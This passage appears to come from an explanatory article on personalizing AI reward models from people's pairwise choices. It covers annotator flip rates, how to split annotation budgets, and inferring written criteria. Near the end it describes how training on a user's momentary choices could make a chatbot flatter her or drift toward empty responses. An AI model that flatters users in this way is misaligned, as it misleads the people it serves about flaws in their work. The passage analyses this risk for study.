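Repeating pairs helps the developer understand the model's mistakes, because her flip rate limits how often any model can match her choices. If the model predicts 70% of them, it has nothing left to learn at a flip rate of 0.3, but at 0.2 it is missing something. Repeating a pair is especially useful when her choice contradicts the model's prediction. If she gives the same answer again, the model may lack a feature, and if she changes it, the first answer was probably a slip. He et al. didn't retest their annotators, so nobody knows how close their 58.1% is to the limit.

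If someone makes only 30 choices, too few of them can be repeats for a developer to measure her flip rate. The developer could instead ask each of 100 people to repeat five pairs. The 500 repeats would give a good estimate of the average flip rate, and so of how accurate the personal models could be on average.

How many people to ask is a question about the first stage of training, in which the network learns the shared features. Barreto and colleagues prove a limit on how far a model's average loss on its training data can be from its average loss for the whole population. Apart from constants, the main part of that limit is

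√(W/(nm) + B/m)

Here m is the number of annotators and n the number of choices from each. W is how much the loss varies from choice to choice for one annotator, and B is how much the average loss varies between annotators. If the developer can afford 1,000 choices, nm is fixed, so only the second term depends on how they are shared out. With W at 0.09 and B at 0.01, the results are:

| Annotators | Choices from each | Typical error |
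|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.010 |

The error is smallest when every choice comes from a new person, and Barreto and colleagues recommend many annotators where this is practical. But with only one choice per person, the network couldn't learn which tastes go together, because no two choices would come from the same person. The formula describes how well the training data represents the population, not how much it reveals about differences between people. In this example, having 100 people make ten choices each gives most of the benefit and still lets the network learn from several choices by the same person.

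The method of Shenfeld and colleagues also needs several people's choices on each pair, but PRISM's participants all judged different conversations. The researchers therefore used choices from language models instead. They consider a large dataset of real people's choices on the same pairs an important goal.

If a question has a right answer, the developer can use several annotators to correct one another. Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, estimate each annotator's flip rate, which is how often their choices reverse the true order, without an answer key. Their algorithm estimates the true order from the items' features and everyone's choices, measures how often each annotator disagrees with that estimate, uses those rates to improve it, and repeats.

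Suppose the features alone make A 60% likely to be better. An annotator with a flip rate of 0.1 picks A, and two with flip rates of 0.4 pick B. The odds in favour of A are then 1.5 × 9 × ⅔ × ⅔, or 6 to 1, although the majority chose B. This is a sensible way to combine votes on a question of fact, but it assumes that a single true order exists, so on a matter of taste it would treat anyone with unusual preferences as unreliable. An annotator who always prefers the Latin explanation of "per capita" would get a high flip rate if most people prefer the calculation, even if she never changed her mind.

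### Turning choices into written criteria

Weights on unnamed features are hard to check. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al.) has a language model propose written principles that could explain a set of choices, then keeps the ones that help a model reproduce those choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) uses a neural network to find features on which responses in a dataset differ, then describes those features in words and measures which ones predict the annotators' choices.

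*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* applies a similar idea to its participants' choices between answers with and without personal facts. In each of five rounds, a language model was shown ten choices and proposed ten criteria that might explain them. It then merged the roughly 50 proposals into a shorter list. In one run, the final list had 12 criteria, of which three concerned the use of personal facts, including whether a response made unwarranted assumptions about the person, and nine concerned the response's general quality and form. The researchers then scored both answers on each criterion and fitted one weight per criterion.

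This model predicted 72.8% of choices by people it hadn't been trained on, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the answers directly and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. With only the strong preferences in the test, the margin of error is about five points. Because the weights were the same for everyone, the result shows that a short written list can capture much of what people have in common. The researchers didn't test whether such a list can capture one person's tastes.

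Finding criteria from one person's choices alone would be much riskier. Suppose a language model generates 50 criteria that have nothing to do with how she chooses, and each matches any given choice half the time. If the criteria are independent, there is a 42% chance that at least one matches nine or more of her ten choices. With 30 choices, the chance that at least one matches 27 or more is about 1 in 5,000. It is safer to find the criteria from many people's choices and use hers only to weight them.

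Written criteria inferred from the five choices have the same problem. "Prefers shorter answers" and "prefers fewer warnings" would both fully explain the choices, and a language model would probably write down whichever sounded more natural.

### Weights and considered values

A personal weight describes how someone chose among the responses she saw. If those responses were all between 100 and 300 words long, a weight of −2.2 for length may fit her choices within that range, but it also implies that she would like an empty response best. Training a chatbot on her personal scores would push it toward empty responses, limited only by the other features and the penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

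One weight may also average over different situations. Suppose an annotator wants warnings in answers about medicine but finds them irritating in recipes. If half her choices concern each topic, her weight for caution could come out near zero, as if she didn't care. The network could learn separate features for caution in medicine and caution in cooking, but each new feature requires more choices from her. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, with 40 choices per person, using more than about six features improved results little further.

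Even accurate weights may not reflect what an annotator would want after thinking about it. Someone who asks for comments on a business plan may pick the response that praises it, and a month later wish she had picked the one that found the flaw. A few such choices would give praise a positive weight, and a chatbot trained on her personal scores would flatter her more. To detect this, a developer could ask her later which response was more useful and compare her answers with her original choices.

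The developer could also show her a summary, such as "You prefer short answers with few warnings", and ask whether she agrees. Her agreement alone would prove little, since most of the people in Wu's experiment accepted a response they hadn't chosen. A better test would be to show her this summary alongside a stranger's and see whether she can tell which is hers. If she can, she could then say which of the habits in her summary she wants the chatbot to follow.
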